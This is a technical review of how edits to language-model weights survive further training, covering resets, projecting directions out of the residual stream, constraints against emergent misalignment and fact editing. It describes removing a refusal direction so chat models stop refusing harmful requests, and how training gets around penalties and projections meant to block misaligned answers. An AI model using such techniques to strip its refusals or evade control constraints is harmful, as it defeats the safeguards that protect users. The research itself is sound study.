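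### Do resets work in transformers?

Most of this evidence comes from small networks or from older designs without attention. The results for transformers, the design behind current language models, are less encouraging. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers that Never Stop Learning*, trained an image-classifying transformer on 200 successive tasks. Its average accuracy was 14.9 percent lower than that of a model trained from scratch for each task. They tried continual backpropagation with five settings on the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, and saw marginal gains at best. An optimizer that adjusts the size of its steps to the changing data did much better.

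Sun and colleagues suggest that replacing individual units is not enough because the attention and feed-forward layers depend on each other. They reset only feed-forward units, so they did not test whether resets in the attention layers would help.

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) provide the most direct measurements for language models. They trained models with 5 to 314 million weights, excluding word embeddings, on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens of each at a time. After each full cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, a ninth language, to measure how fast it learned, then discarded the copy.

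Training on other languages helped at first, especially in the larger models, but eventually every model began to learn Vietnamese more slowly. The decline started later in larger models, though the delay grew less than proportionally with model size. For a model with a billion weights, three times the size of the largest tested, extrapolating the fitted trend puts the start of the decline at about 1.8 trillion tokens. Three of the smaller models also declined when trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so the decline doesn't require abrupt changes of task.

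Dormant units explain only part of the decline in learning. More than 95 percent of the feed-forward units in one layer became dormant in the model with 53 million weights, and nearly 80 percent did in one layer of the model with 106 million. But in the model with 12 million weights, the share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle, while learning continued to deteriorate. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that resets might help but did not test them. Their models use GELU, whose units seldom fall completely silent, so the dormant units are only loosely comparable to dead ReLU units, which get stuck at zero.

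Resetting individual weights may suit transformers better than resetting whole units, since it can also be applied to the attention matrices. Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Reinitializing Weights vs Units for Maintaining Plasticity in Neural Networks* and found that resetting weights preserved plasticity in a wider variety of settings.

Transformers may not always need resets. In *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025), a transformer that also trained on stored past examples kept its plasticity on all the problems tested and improved as the number of tasks grew. The problems were simple, and the proposed explanation, that the transformer learns new tasks from the examples in its input, is a conjecture.

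Loss of plasticity could in principle help an edit last. Prakash, He and colleagues report in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* that before a network fails to learn a new task, the loss becomes nearly flat in most directions, so gradient descent has little slope to follow. The displaced weight in the first toy example also stays where it is if the loss is flat. A model late in a very long run might therefore be slower to relearn what an edit removed. None of these experiments tests that, and the slowdown in the multilingual models was probably too small to protect an edit much.

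## A direction projected out of the weights

Pruning and resetting act on whole units, but many behaviours correspond better to a *direction*, a fixed pattern spread across thousands of activations. An edit can remove a direction without zeroing any unit. Glass and colleagues removed one direction from five finished language models, strengthened another, and then fine-tuned the models. They measured both the weights and the behaviour afterwards, so their results show how far an edit's survival in the weights can diverge from its survival in behaviour.

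Their experiment is less like a mid-run edit than the pruning of location neurons was, because that training resumed on the same task. Here the models had already finished training, the later data was new, and the learning rate was low. Other researchers have kept a projection active while a model trains and turned it off only at the end. That is closer to an edit within a run, but those were fine-tuning runs, and no training followed once the projection was off.

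### From activations to weights

Inside a transformer, each token has a list of several thousand numbers, *h*, called the *residual stream*. Every attention and feed-forward block takes this list as input and adds its output to it. A direction *d* is a list of the same length with norm 1. The product dᵀh multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives the amount of *d* in *h*. Some behaviours depend heavily on this number. For example, removing one direction can stop a chat model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it can make the model refuse harmless ones.

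To remove the direction from the activations, one subtracts the part of *h* that lies along it:

h′ = h − d(dᵀh)

Suppose *h* is (2, 1) and *d* is (0.6, 0.8). Then dᵀh is 2, and subtracting 2*d* from *h* leaves (0.8, −0.6). This operation, called a *projection*, makes the product with *d* zero and leaves the part of *h* at right angles to *d* unchanged.

The same result is possible without touching the activations. A block's contribution to the stream is Wz, where *z* is the block's internal activity and W is its output matrix. Removing the direction from that contribution gives

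Wz − d(dᵀWz) = (W − ddᵀW)z

Replacing W once with W − ddᵀW therefore has the same effect as projecting the block's output every time the model runs. Making this replacement in every matrix that writes to the stream, including the token embedding matrix, removes the direction from the stream entirely. Subtracting only a fraction of ddᵀW weakens the direction, and adding that fraction amplifies it. The change to each matrix has rank one, as do some edits that write facts into a model.

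Nothing prevents further training from undoing this edit. The edited matrices no longer write along *d*, but later layers still respond to it. If a small component along *d* would lower the loss, the gradient pushes the matrices to write it again. Similarly, a unit with only one of its two weights zeroed can grow back from the first step.

### Five models, two edits and two kinds of training

Glass and colleagues used three Llama models with 3 to 8 billion weights, SOLAR-10.7B and Qwen3-14B. They tested two edits, one that suppressed refusal and one that amplified a direction associated with brief answers. They removed the refusal direction completely in the Llama models and weakened it by different amounts in different layers of Qwen and SOLAR. They also varied the brevity edit by layer, because amplifying the direction equally in every layer produced degenerate text.

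They then trained each edited model in two separate ways, updating all the weights. Supervised fine-tuning used 262,144 example answers from OpenOrca over 1,024 steps. If about 0.1 percent of those answers are refusals, each model was trained on about 260 refusals, or roughly one every four steps. Reinforcement learning ran for about 420 steps, and a reward model scored the edited models' answers. The reward model gave low scores for complying with harmful prompts, which were about as rare as the refusals in OpenOrca.

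The opposing pressure was probably weaker under reinforcement learning, because a model that almost never refuses seldom generates a refusal for the reward model to score highly. The learning rate was also ten times lower. Glass and colleagues warn against attributing any difference between the two to the training method.

Their measure of survival in behaviour is called *preservation*:

preservation = (score before the edit − score after training) / (score before the edit − score after the edit)

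A value of 1 means that all of the edit's effect remains, 0 means that none of it does, and a value above 1 means that training strengthened it. Llama-3-8B refused 98 percent of 100 harmful prompts before the edit, 4 percent after it, and 45 percent after supervised fine-tuning. Its preservation is (0.98 − 0.45) / (0.98 − 0.04), or 0.56, so fine-tuning removed 44 percent of the effect. After reinforcement learning it refused 3 percent, which gives a preservation of 1.01.

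The table shows refusal rates for all five models, along with rates for the unedited twins after the same supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The last two columns give preservation after SFT and after reinforcement learning (RL).

| Model | Before edit | After edit | Edited, then SFT | Unedited twin, SFT | Preservation, SFT | Preservation, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 99% | 0.38 | 1.00 |
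| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 99% | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 96% | 0.56 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 98% | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 79% | −0.04 | 0.89 |

On average, the refusal edit lost 69 percent of its effect under supervised fine-tuning and 2 percent under reinforcement learning.

The differences between models are too large to come from the choice of test prompts alone. The 95 percent interval for preservation runs from 0.46 to 0.66 for Llama-3-8B and from 0.08 to 0.23 for Qwen. The effect of chance in training is harder to judge, because Glass and colleagues repeated only one condition, Qwen's refusal edit followed by reinforcement learning. Its five runs ended with refusal rates between 13 and 16 percent. That range is narrow, but behaviour hardly changed in that condition, so the runs are little guide to variation under supervised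 fine-tuning.

The reason for the spread is also unclear. Qwen and SOLAR preserved the least, and they are the two models in which the researchers only weakened the direction, so either the model or the type of edit could be responsible.

SOLAR's negative value exaggerates its recovery. The same training raised the refusal rate of its unedited copy to 79 percent, so the edited model still refused 17 points less often than it would have without the edit. Another way to measure the surviving effect is to divide the gap between the edited and unedited models after training by the gap that the edit first created. By that measure, 30 percent of the effect survived in SOLAR, and the average for the five models is 38 percent instead of 31.

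The brevity edit did better under supervised fine-tuning, with an average preservation of 0.73, but results varied widely by model. The Llama models scored between 1.00 and 1.22, Qwen 0.29 and SOLAR −0.03. Qwen's low score overstates the loss, because its answers were short to begin with and training lengthened them by only about 10 tokens. SOLAR's answers lengthened much more, from 72 tokens back up to 128. Glass and colleagues report unedited twins for brevity only under reinforcement learning, where preservation averaged 1.03. Without that comparison for supervised fine-tuning, some of the changes in answer length there may be unrelated to the edit.

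### The behaviour returned but the edit stayed

For survival in the weights, Glass and colleagues compared how strongly the edited matrices write along *d* at three points:

recovery ratio = (‖dᵀW‖ after training − ‖dᵀW‖ after the edit) / (‖dᵀW‖ before the edit − ‖dᵀW‖ after the edit)

A ratio of 0 means training restored none of the direction's strength, and 1 means it restored all of it. Over all 20 runs, the average was 0.004 and the highest value was below 0.02. In the refusal runs with supervised fine-tuning, where 69 percent of the behavioural effect vanished, the ratio averaged 0.01. Runs in which more of the behaviour returned did not have reliably higher ratios (the correlation was 0.23, well within chance for 20 runs).

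The recovery ratio compares only strengths, so Glass and colleagues also measured how much of the training update pointed back towards the old weights. By this measure, training reversed at most 0.79 percent of any edit and 0.09 percent on average. The highest figure came from SOLAR's refusal edit under supervised fine-tuning, the run in which behaviour recovered most completely.

Training did act on the edited direction, *d*. Relative to the original weights, the update along *d* was on average 2.9 times as large as the update along a random direction, as one would expect if later layers still responded to *d*. In the six runs where the edit had removed the direction completely, the blocks began to write along *d* again, very slightly, but in response to different internal activity. The new pattern was almost at right angles to the old one, with an average cosine of 0.071.

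These small percentages are largely due to the short training at a low learning rate. The update was only about 0.55 percent of the size of the original weights along a random direction, and 1.2 percent along *d*. Complete removal changes the component along *d* by 100 percent, so a run that moves the weights by about 1 percent cannot reverse it, whatever its data contains. A resumed pretraining run, with a higher learning rate and perhaps hundreds of thousands of steps, could reverse far more. It is more surprising that the small update in this experiment brought back most of the refusals.

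How refusal returned is unknown. In the toy example of *N* weights with a shared output, intact weights compensate for the zeroed one, and something similar may have happened here. Glass and colleagues suggest that the models came to refuse by another route, using either existing mechanisms or new ones, but they did not trace it. They measured the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward blocks but not the matrices that compute queries, keys and values, where some of the recovery could lie.

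They also did not test applying the edit again after fine-tuning. They expect that a second edit along *d* would do little, as would be the case if refusal now depended on other directions.

Glass and colleagues attribute the behavioural losses to opposing pressure from the training data. OpenOrca contains refusals but few examples that contradict brevity, and the refusal edit lost more of its effect than the brevity edit. This explanation is reasonable, but the comparison is loose because one edit removes a direction, the other amplifies one, and their scores have different ranges. SOLAR also lost its brevity completely without any obvious pressure to write longer answers. A firmer test would vary the share of refusals in the training data, including a version with none, which Glass and colleagues acknowledge they did not do.

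Developers cannot tell from inspecting the weights whether this kind of edit still works, so they have to test the behaviour again after fine-tuning.

### Keeping the projection active during training

One can project a direction out at every training step, instead of editing the weights once, and stop when training ends. kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, used this method to control what models learn from narrow data. Their main case was *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained to write code with security flaws also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They wanted the model to learn the coding task without also learning to give those harmful answers.

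The researchers chose directions that seemed to represent unwanted concepts, such as crime or violence. During fine-tuning, they projected these directions out of the activations on the forward pass and out of the gradients on the backward pass. The model therefore had to reduce its loss without using those concepts. They then turned off the projection and tested the model.

The benefit persisted after the projection ended. Misaligned answers fell 18-fold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B, although the article's introduction gives the reduction as tenfold. Both models could still write insecure code. Less learning overall does not explain the result, because models trained on fewer insecure examples were much more misaligned at the same level of task skill. Removing random directions also helped less than removing the chosen ones.

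In other tests, the training questions always contained a misleading cue, such as a link between gender and profession, and the test questions reversed it. After ordinary fine-tuning, models often answered almost none of the reversed questions correctly. Keeping the projection active during training raised accuracy to nearly 100 percent in some cases. The projection did not help where the experimenters failed to find separate directions for two related grammatical concepts.

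Lifting the projection does not necessarily release a stronger version of the concept. Fel and colleagues extend their result about frozen weights from the two-layer network to networks with residual connections, where it holds only for the output matrix just below the projection. Matrices in earlier blocks can still change along the removed direction.

kh4dien and colleagues tested what a model learns while an edit is active, but did not continue training after lifting it. If the same insecure code stayed in the data, ordinary updates could presumably teach the model what the projection had kept out. The BERT experiment with suppressed attention did include training after release, and there the outcome depended on how long the suppression had lasted.

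### Blocking activations and blocking gradients

Concept ablation fine-tuning both changes the activations that the rest of the model receives and blocks the gradients that would otherwise train earlier layers to use the removed directions. In an online discussion of the method, Casademunt described tests that separated these two effects in the same two models.

In one model, changing only the activations worked almost as well as the full method. In the other it did nothing, and blocking only the gradients recovered most of the benefit. Neither half alone was enough in both models.

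One explanation for the effect of projecting a direction out of the activations is that they normally point away from misalignment along that direction, so setting the component to zero pushes them towards misalignment. The model would then already fit the insecure code somewhat better, and training would build less of the misaligned tendency into the weights. The push disappears when the projection is removed.

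To test this, Casademunt replaced the projection with a constant push along the same directions. In the model where changing the activations had worked, pushing in the direction of the projection's average effect reduced misalignment, while in the other model only pushing the opposite way did. The pushes had to be three to five times as large as the average projection to come close to the full benefit.

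Blocking gradients alone leaves the concept in the activations. Earlier layers no longer learn to produce more of it through the blocked directions, but later layers can learn to respond to it more strongly. The model can also use other directions that lead to similar behaviour. Casademunt suggests that in the model where blocking gradients did work, no alternative may have been easy enough to learn, but describes the difference between the two models as an open question.

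*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a similar contrast in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Projecting a small set of directions out of the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while projecting out a random set of the same size left it at 27.5 percent. Removing the chosen directions from the weight gradients instead had no effect; the rate was 26.6 percent with this filter and 26.7 percent without it.

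The two interventions were not perfectly matched, because the runs with filtered gradients trained only two types of weight matrix and the others trained seven. The successful projection also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice in its training data. It may have blocked the model's ability to play a bad character at all, which is much more than the experiment set out to remove.

Timing also made a difference. When Nadaf applied the projection only at the end, to a model that had already become misaligned, it removed 36 percent of the misaligned answers. The directions seem to matter more for learning the behaviour than for producing it later.

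Pushing activations away from an unwanted direction during training can backfire, which fits Casademunt's account. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) did this while fine-tuning Qwen models on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from about 19 to 28 percent in the 32-billion-parameter model and from about 24 to 50 percent in the 7-billion-parameter model. Random pushes of the same size caused no increase. A likely reason is that training compensated for the push by strengthening the tendency toward misaligned answers.

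### When training gets around an active constraint

Even a constraint that stays in place can lose its effect as training continues. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on bad financial advice with a penalty on 20 features in its twentieth layer. Each feature is a direction in the model's activations, identified by a separate network trained on them. The penalty applied whenever a feature moved further towards misalignment than it did in a frozen copy of the original model.

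After one epoch, the strongest penalty had cut misaligned answers from 40 to 2.8 percent, though 12 percent of answers were incoherent. A weaker penalty removed an average of 93 percent of the misalignment across six kinds of training data, with little loss of quality. Over further epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties still active.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu investigated how misalignment returned despite the penalty. It still returned when they froze every layer after the twentieth, so changes to the later layers were not needed to get around the penalty. They also took a model in which misalignment had returned and, as it generated each token, replaced its activations at the twentieth layer with those of the original model. The misaligned answers disappeared, so the signal behind them was already present at that layer, in directions the penalty did not cover. Penalizing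 newly found features as well kept misalignment lower, but did not rule out other ways around the penalty.

A strict projection may hold for longer than a penalty because it removes the direction completely instead of only penalizing it. Nadaf reports that misalignment did not return during a second epoch with the projection active, but one extra epoch on a different model is weak evidence that it would never return.

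Another response is to find the direction again at intervals and update the projection. Fel and colleagues tried this in a small network that had already learned a task from seven inputs. They projected out the direction that carried one of the inputs and let training continue. When they kept the projection fixed, the input was fully readable along other directions within 100 steps.

When they recomputed the projection every 20 steps, it removed each new copy for the first few hundred steps. Then the network switched to a nonlinear code, in which the sign it used to encode the removed input depended on the other inputs, so no single direction carried that input. By step 800, a newly computed projection hardly lowered the network's accuracy, which stayed within 0.01 of the best possible 0.79. Without the input, the network could have reached only 0.61. Decoding the input required a nonlinear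 layer above the projection, and in a version without that layer, accuracy fell to chance.

Fel and colleagues found a related effect in DINOv2, an image model, which they trained to classify birds in images where the background always matched the bird's class. They erased all linear information about the background at the ninth layer and kept the erasure active during training. Linear detectors at that layer performed close to chance, but a nonlinear detector still identified the background almost perfectly, and linear detectors could detect it again two layers later.

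## Facts written into a model

Developers can change a single fact in a model by adding text with the new fact to the training data, or by computing a change to the weights that makes the model give the new answer. Experiments with added text come closer to a mid-run edit in that the same pretraining run continues afterwards. But the model learns the fact by ordinary training, so the change is not strictly an edit. Computed changes are edits, but the main studies of how long they last used finished models and fine-tuned them on other data.

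### Invented facts in a pretraining run

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed the pretraining of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They restored the optimizer state and kept the original data and learning-rate schedule. They added 120 passages to the data about things that don't exist, such as the "Zorgon-Calidus government" of Mars. Forty passages appeared ten times in identical wording, 100 steps apart. Another forty appeared equally often but were paraphrased differently each time, and the last forty appeared once. The models then trained for another 1,500 steps without the passages.

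To measure what the models had learned, Chang and colleagues removed the final phrase from sentences about the invented facts and recorded the log probability of the correct ending. It rose after each insertion, reached a peak within about 50 steps as Adam's momentum played out, and then fell. They define the retained share *t* steps after the last peak as

R(t) = (log probability at *t* − log probability before the first insertion) / (log probability at the peak − log probability before the first insertion)

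Plotted against the logarithm of *t*, this share fell along a nearly straight line:

R(t) ≈ a · log₁₀(T / t)

Here *a* is the share lost each time the number of steps grows tenfold, and *T* is the step at which nothing remains. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, but a power law plots as a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic.

For the 7-billion-weight model at 500 billion tokens, with repeated passages and sentences taken directly from them, *a* is 0.25 and *T* is about 25,000 steps, or 105 billion tokens. Half of the gain is gone after 250 steps, three quarters after 2,500 and all after 25,000. Unlike the displacement in the first toy example, the gain has no fixed half-life, and each further quarter takes ten times as long to disappear as the one before. A change spread over steep and flat directions of the loss could fade this way, though Chang and colleagues did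 not test that explanation.

The value of *T* is extrapolated far beyond the end of the runs. It roughly agrees with Bordt and colleagues' finding that most of the gain from inserted benchmark questions had disappeared after 25,000 steps.

### Paraphrases, batches and learning rates

Chang and colleagues conclude that paraphrased passages fade more slowly than repeated ones. The table shows the retained share for the same model, calculated from their fitted values. "Reworded" test sentences state the fact in different words from the passage.

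| Passages | Test sentences | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated | Exact | 85% | 60% | 35% | 10% |
| Paraphrased | Exact | 79% | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Repeated | Reworded | 84% | 59% | 34% | 9% |
| Paraphrased | Reworded | 76% | 53% | 30% | 7% |

Paraphrasing has a small advantage here, but not on reworded sentences. In the 1-billion-weight model at the same stage, paraphrased passages faded faster on both kinds of sentence. The more reliable finding is that repetition produced a higher peak but no lasting benefit, since the two methods had reached similar log probabilities by step 2,000.

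Smaller batches also seem to make models lose facts sooner. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, *a* rose from 0.25 to 0.31 and the point of total loss fell from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion. Most of this 37-fold drop comes from each step covering a sixteenth as many tokens. In steps, the point of total loss fell only from about 25,000 to 11,000. The small-batch runs also began with an empty optimizer state, which could account for some of the remaining difference.

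Forgetting slows as the learning rate falls. At 1.5 trillion tokens, *a* was 0.20 instead of 0.25, and the learning rate was less than half its value at 500 billion. When Chang and colleagues trained all three checkpoints at the same constant rate, the late one no longer forgot more slowly. *Octen-WebGR* (2026), which describes a model that memorizes web pages for a search system, measures forgetting by the sum of the learning rates over the steps since a page last appeared. The model had half forgotten a page when this sum reached about 0.42, and had forgotten it above 0.56. It retained pages well through 5,900 further steps if the learning rate was low. The run used no weight decay, so the forgetting must have come from later updates interfering with what the model had stored.

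A falling learning rate can also hide forgetting when only the finished model is tested. In the OLMo 2 experiments of *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a document that appeared once left about as strong a trace in the final model whether it appeared early or late in training. Intermediate checkpoints showed that each trace had spiked and then mostly faded. The traces of late documents had less time to fade, but the learning rate was lower when the model saw those documents, and the two effects happened to cancel. They need not cancel in other training runs, and in *Hubble* (2025), which repeated its inserted texts many times, models retained early insertions less well than late ones.

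The same fast-then-slow pattern appears in other settings. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that a model's loss on a batch of pretraining data was lowest about 25 steps after the model trained on it, and then rose slowly. In *FOREVER* (2026), a small model fine-tuned on a series of tasks forgot earlier ones about seven times faster in the first 60 steps than later on. A test soon after an insertion is therefore weak evidence of how much will remain at the end of a long run.

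The stage of pretraining may also affect how well a model learns inserted facts and how much else it forgets. In *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) inserted the same kind of invented passages while training OLMo checkpoints on medical abstracts. Later checkpoints relied on a narrower set of feed-forward units, learned the passages less well and lost more of their general abilities. When the researchers strengthened the incoming weights of the less active half of the feed-forward units before training, the final checkpoint learned more and forgot less. However, they trained all the checkpoints at the same learning rate, which was a larger increase for the later ones because their rate had already fallen. They also measured forgetting on six general tests, so their results don't show how long the invented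 facts lasted.

### How ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit change a fact

An editing method solves for the weights that produce a fact instead of learning them through gradient updates. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit treat a feed-forward block as a memory. The block's first matrix and activation function turn its input into a pattern of activity *k*, called the *key*. The second matrix W turns the key into an output Wk, called the *value*, which the block adds to the residual stream.

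To change the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple, ROME finds the key that the product's name produces in one chosen layer. It then searches for a value *v* that makes the model answer "Apple", and changes W so that this key produces it. The simplest such change is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Suppose one row of W is (1, 1) and the key is (1, 2), so the output is 3, and the edit should raise it to 8. The formula adds 5 · (1, 2) / 5, which turns the row into (2, 3). The output for the key is then 2 + 6 = 8. The output for (2, −1), which is at right angles to the key, is still 1. But the output for (1, 0), which partly overlaps with the key, rises from 1 to 2, so the edit can disturb other facts. ROME uses a refined version of the formula that reduces such side effects on keys the model commonly uses.

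MEMIT extends the method to many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. AlphaEdit adds a stricter safeguard by removing every part of the change that would respond to the keys of knowledge the editor wants to preserve. The remaining change acts only in the *null space* of those keys, the directions at right angles to all of them. In practice the separation is approximate, because keys from real text leave few directions completely unused.

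### Fine-tuning an edited model

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) applied 100, 1,000 or 10,000 edits to GPT-J, GPT2-XL, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, which have between 1.5 and 8 billion weights. They made the edits with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND, which trains a separate network to compute the changes. They then fine-tuned the models on commonsense questions or HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. In total, they compared 254 configurations of edits, models and training.

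The fine-tuning used three methods. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. DoRA is a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately.

The table shows the success rate for 1,000 edits from zsRE, a question-answering dataset. An edit on zsRE counts as successful only if the model ranks the new answer highest. The later training used commonsense questions.

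| Model and method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 85.3% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 81.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT2-XL, MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 45.2% | 81.2% |
| GPT2-XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 46.0% | 10.2% |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 51.5% | 24.4% |

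In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, full fine-tuning reduced the success of AlphaEdit edits on Llama 2 from 93.23 to 24.36 percent, and that of 100 AlphaEdit edits on GPT2-XL from 97 to 18 percent. They nevertheless identify a smaller drop as the largest, the fall from 93.23 to 50.45 percent for the same Llama 2 edits after LoRA fine-tuning.

In other cases, the edits survived. Full fine-tuning hardly affected 1,000 edits to GPT-J, and it raised the success of MEMIT edits to GPT2-XL by 3.4 points. Cheng and colleagues attribute such gains to conflicts between edits. If one edit raises the probability of "English" as an answer and another lowers it, fine-tuning that erases the second can allow the first to work. They don't explain why, of the treatments they tested, full fine-tuning weakens edits least in GPT-J and most in Llama 2, and their average across models hides this difference.

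LoRA freezes the original matrices, so the edits stay in the weights, but many of them stop working. Removing the matrices LoRA adds would make those edits work again.

The choice of fine-tuning data also had some effect. When GPT-J was given 100 MEMIT edits and then fine-tuned with DoRA, the edit success rate was 90 percent after training on commonsense questions and 76 percent after training on HotpotQA. A dataset rich in facts may interfere more with stored facts, although the difference was small or absent in some other comparisons.

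These broad patterns are more reliable than the individual figures. For example, the numbers for Llama 2 with 1,000 MEMIT edits are identical for two different datasets, probably because of a copying error.

### Edited facts compared with pretrained ones

Fine-tuning can damage any knowledge, so the question is whether edited facts are more fragile than other facts. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared 50 edited facts with 100 facts the model had learned in pretraining. They chose facts that the original model answered confidently, and filtered the fine-tuning data to remove text that shared keywords with those facts, so the later training didn't directly contradict the edits.

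After Llama3-8B was fine-tuned on instructions and answers, 37 percent of the facts edited with ROME remained, compared with 82 percent of the pretrained facts. When Wen and Zhang instead edited the facts by briefly fine-tuning a single layer, 63 percent remained. MALMEN, which like MEND uses a trained network to compute the changes, preserved the most edits, at 82 percent.

Even that tie may overstate how well the edits survive fine-tuning. In their experiments with GPT-2 XL, the share of pretrained facts that the model answered correctly fell from 100 to about 80 percent when the model was edited, and later fine-tuning hardly changed it. The model answered all the edited facts correctly just after the edit, so their entire loss came from fine-tuning.

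High confidence didn't protect the edits either. GPT-2 XL gave edited answers an average probability above 99 percent, compared with about 60 percent for pretrained ones, yet it lost the edited answers more easily. In the Windows Mobile example, the probability of "Apple" fell from 99 percent after the edit to 30 percent within 0.4 passes through the fine-tuning data, and "Apple" had left the top three answers by 1.6 passes. Fine-tuning can remove an edit without restoring the original fact. After two passes, the most likely answers were Intel, Nokia and Google rather than the original "Microsoft". Cheng and colleagues saw similar substitutions, including a model that answered "London" when the original fact was "Paris" and the edited one "Philadelphia".

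### Does it help to freeze the edited layer?

Wen and Zhang tested this on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. In one experiment, they edited an early layer, froze everything up to a chosen depth and fine-tuned only the layers above it. Edited facts lasted longer the more layers they froze. When they trained only the layers above the fortieth, edited facts survived as well as pretrained ones.

That benefit can't come only from protecting the edited weights, because freezing the first ten layers already protects them completely. Later layers have to turn the stored value into an answer, so changes there can break the edit too. In another experiment, Wen and Zhang edited layer 10 and then fine-tuned five adjacent layers at a time. Edited facts fared worst when this window was centred on layer 10. This is better evidence that the edited layer is especially vulnerable, because every window was the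 same size and training stopped at the same level of performance.

Cheng and colleagues report a less encouraging result for Llama 2 with AlphaEdit. When they fine-tuned only the layers they had not edited, success on 1,000 edits fell from 100 to 60 percent. They conclude that training all the layers does less damage, leaving success at 91 percent, but that figure matches their main results for GPT2-XL. Their main results for Llama 2 range from 49 to 57 percent, depending on the type of fine-tuning. If the Llama 2 results are right, freezing the edited layers helped slightly at most.

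Freezing also leaves fewer weights for learning the new task, and a model with edits in many layers would have little left to train.

### Why edited facts fade

Wen and Zhang propose that edited facts are fragile because they are stored in only a few layers, while pretraining spreads facts over many. The results from five-layer windows support this, but other comparisons don't. MEMIT spread its changes over six layers and still retained fewer facts than ROME, which changed one, although MEMIT also had to store ten facts at a time. In Llama3-8B, single-layer fine-tuning preserved far more facts than ROME. Evidently, how a method writes a fact matters as well as how many layers it changes.

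Another proposal is that editing relies on a single phrasing, while pretraining presents a fact in many. The most direct test is the paraphrased passages in the OLMo runs, which gave only a small and inconsistent advantage. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, provide stronger evidence for a related claim. They gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts either with AlphaEdit or by fine-tuning it on 40,000 varied synthetic documents per fact, mixed with ordinary web text. Models trained on the documents used the facts in related tasks and usually defended them in debate, while models edited with AlphaEdit did poorly at both. Slocum and colleagues did not train the models further, so their results don't show whether the facts would survive more gradient updates.

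Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's edits are vulnerable because they are written into the null space. Existing knowledge doesn't use these directions, so fine-tuning can overwrite them without raising the loss. In most of their comparisons, fine-tuning did lower AlphaEdit's scores more than MEMIT's. After 100 edits to Llama 2, for instance, LoRA lowered AlphaEdit's score by 35 points and MEMIT's by 10.

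This explanation is incomplete because a direction that doesn't affect the loss also receives no gradient. When an input with key *q* produces an error signal *g* at the block's output, gradient descent changes W by −η · g · qᵀ. The output for the edited key *k* then changes by −η · g · (qᵀk), which is zero if the two keys are at right angles. An edit in unused directions should therefore survive plain gradient descent in that layer.

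Fine-tuning must affect the edit in some other way. The fine-tuning data may produce keys that the editor didn't protect, or training may change earlier layers so that the same product name produces a different key. AlphaEdit could be especially sensitive to a shift in the key. If only a tenth of a key's length lies in the null space, the change to W must be ten times as large to produce the same new value, and small movements of the key in those directions have ten times the effect. None of these experiments tests this possibility, so it would be worth measuring how far the edited keys move during fine-tuning.

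### Early exposure to later training data

If how a model learns something affects how long it retains it, developers could prepare for later fine-tuning during pretraining. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 135 million and 1 billion weights on web text, post-trained them on a specialized collection, such as writing about music, and then fine-tuned them on another subject, such as chemistry. In some runs, they also included part or all of that specialized collection in the pretraining data.

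Early exposure made almost no difference to the loss on music immediately after post-training, which ran until the models stopped improving. After the chemistry training, though, models with more early exposure had forgotten less. Seeing more music in total doesn't explain this benefit, because it also appeared in a test where every model saw the music data exactly once, divided between pretraining and post-training. In that test, models that saw all of the music during post-training did best at first, but models that had seen some of it during pretraining did better after the chemistry training.

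Feng and colleagues explain this with a two-layer linear network. A feature that starts at zero in both layers stays at zero, as does a unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are both zero. Without early exposure, post-training can't develop music-specific features and has to alter features shared with other tasks, which chemistry training then overwrites. Early exposure makes the music-specific features nonzero, post-training strengthens them, and chemistry training doesn't change them because its inputs never activate them. That last condition is an assumption, so the model shows how the benefit could arise but not how well real features separate.

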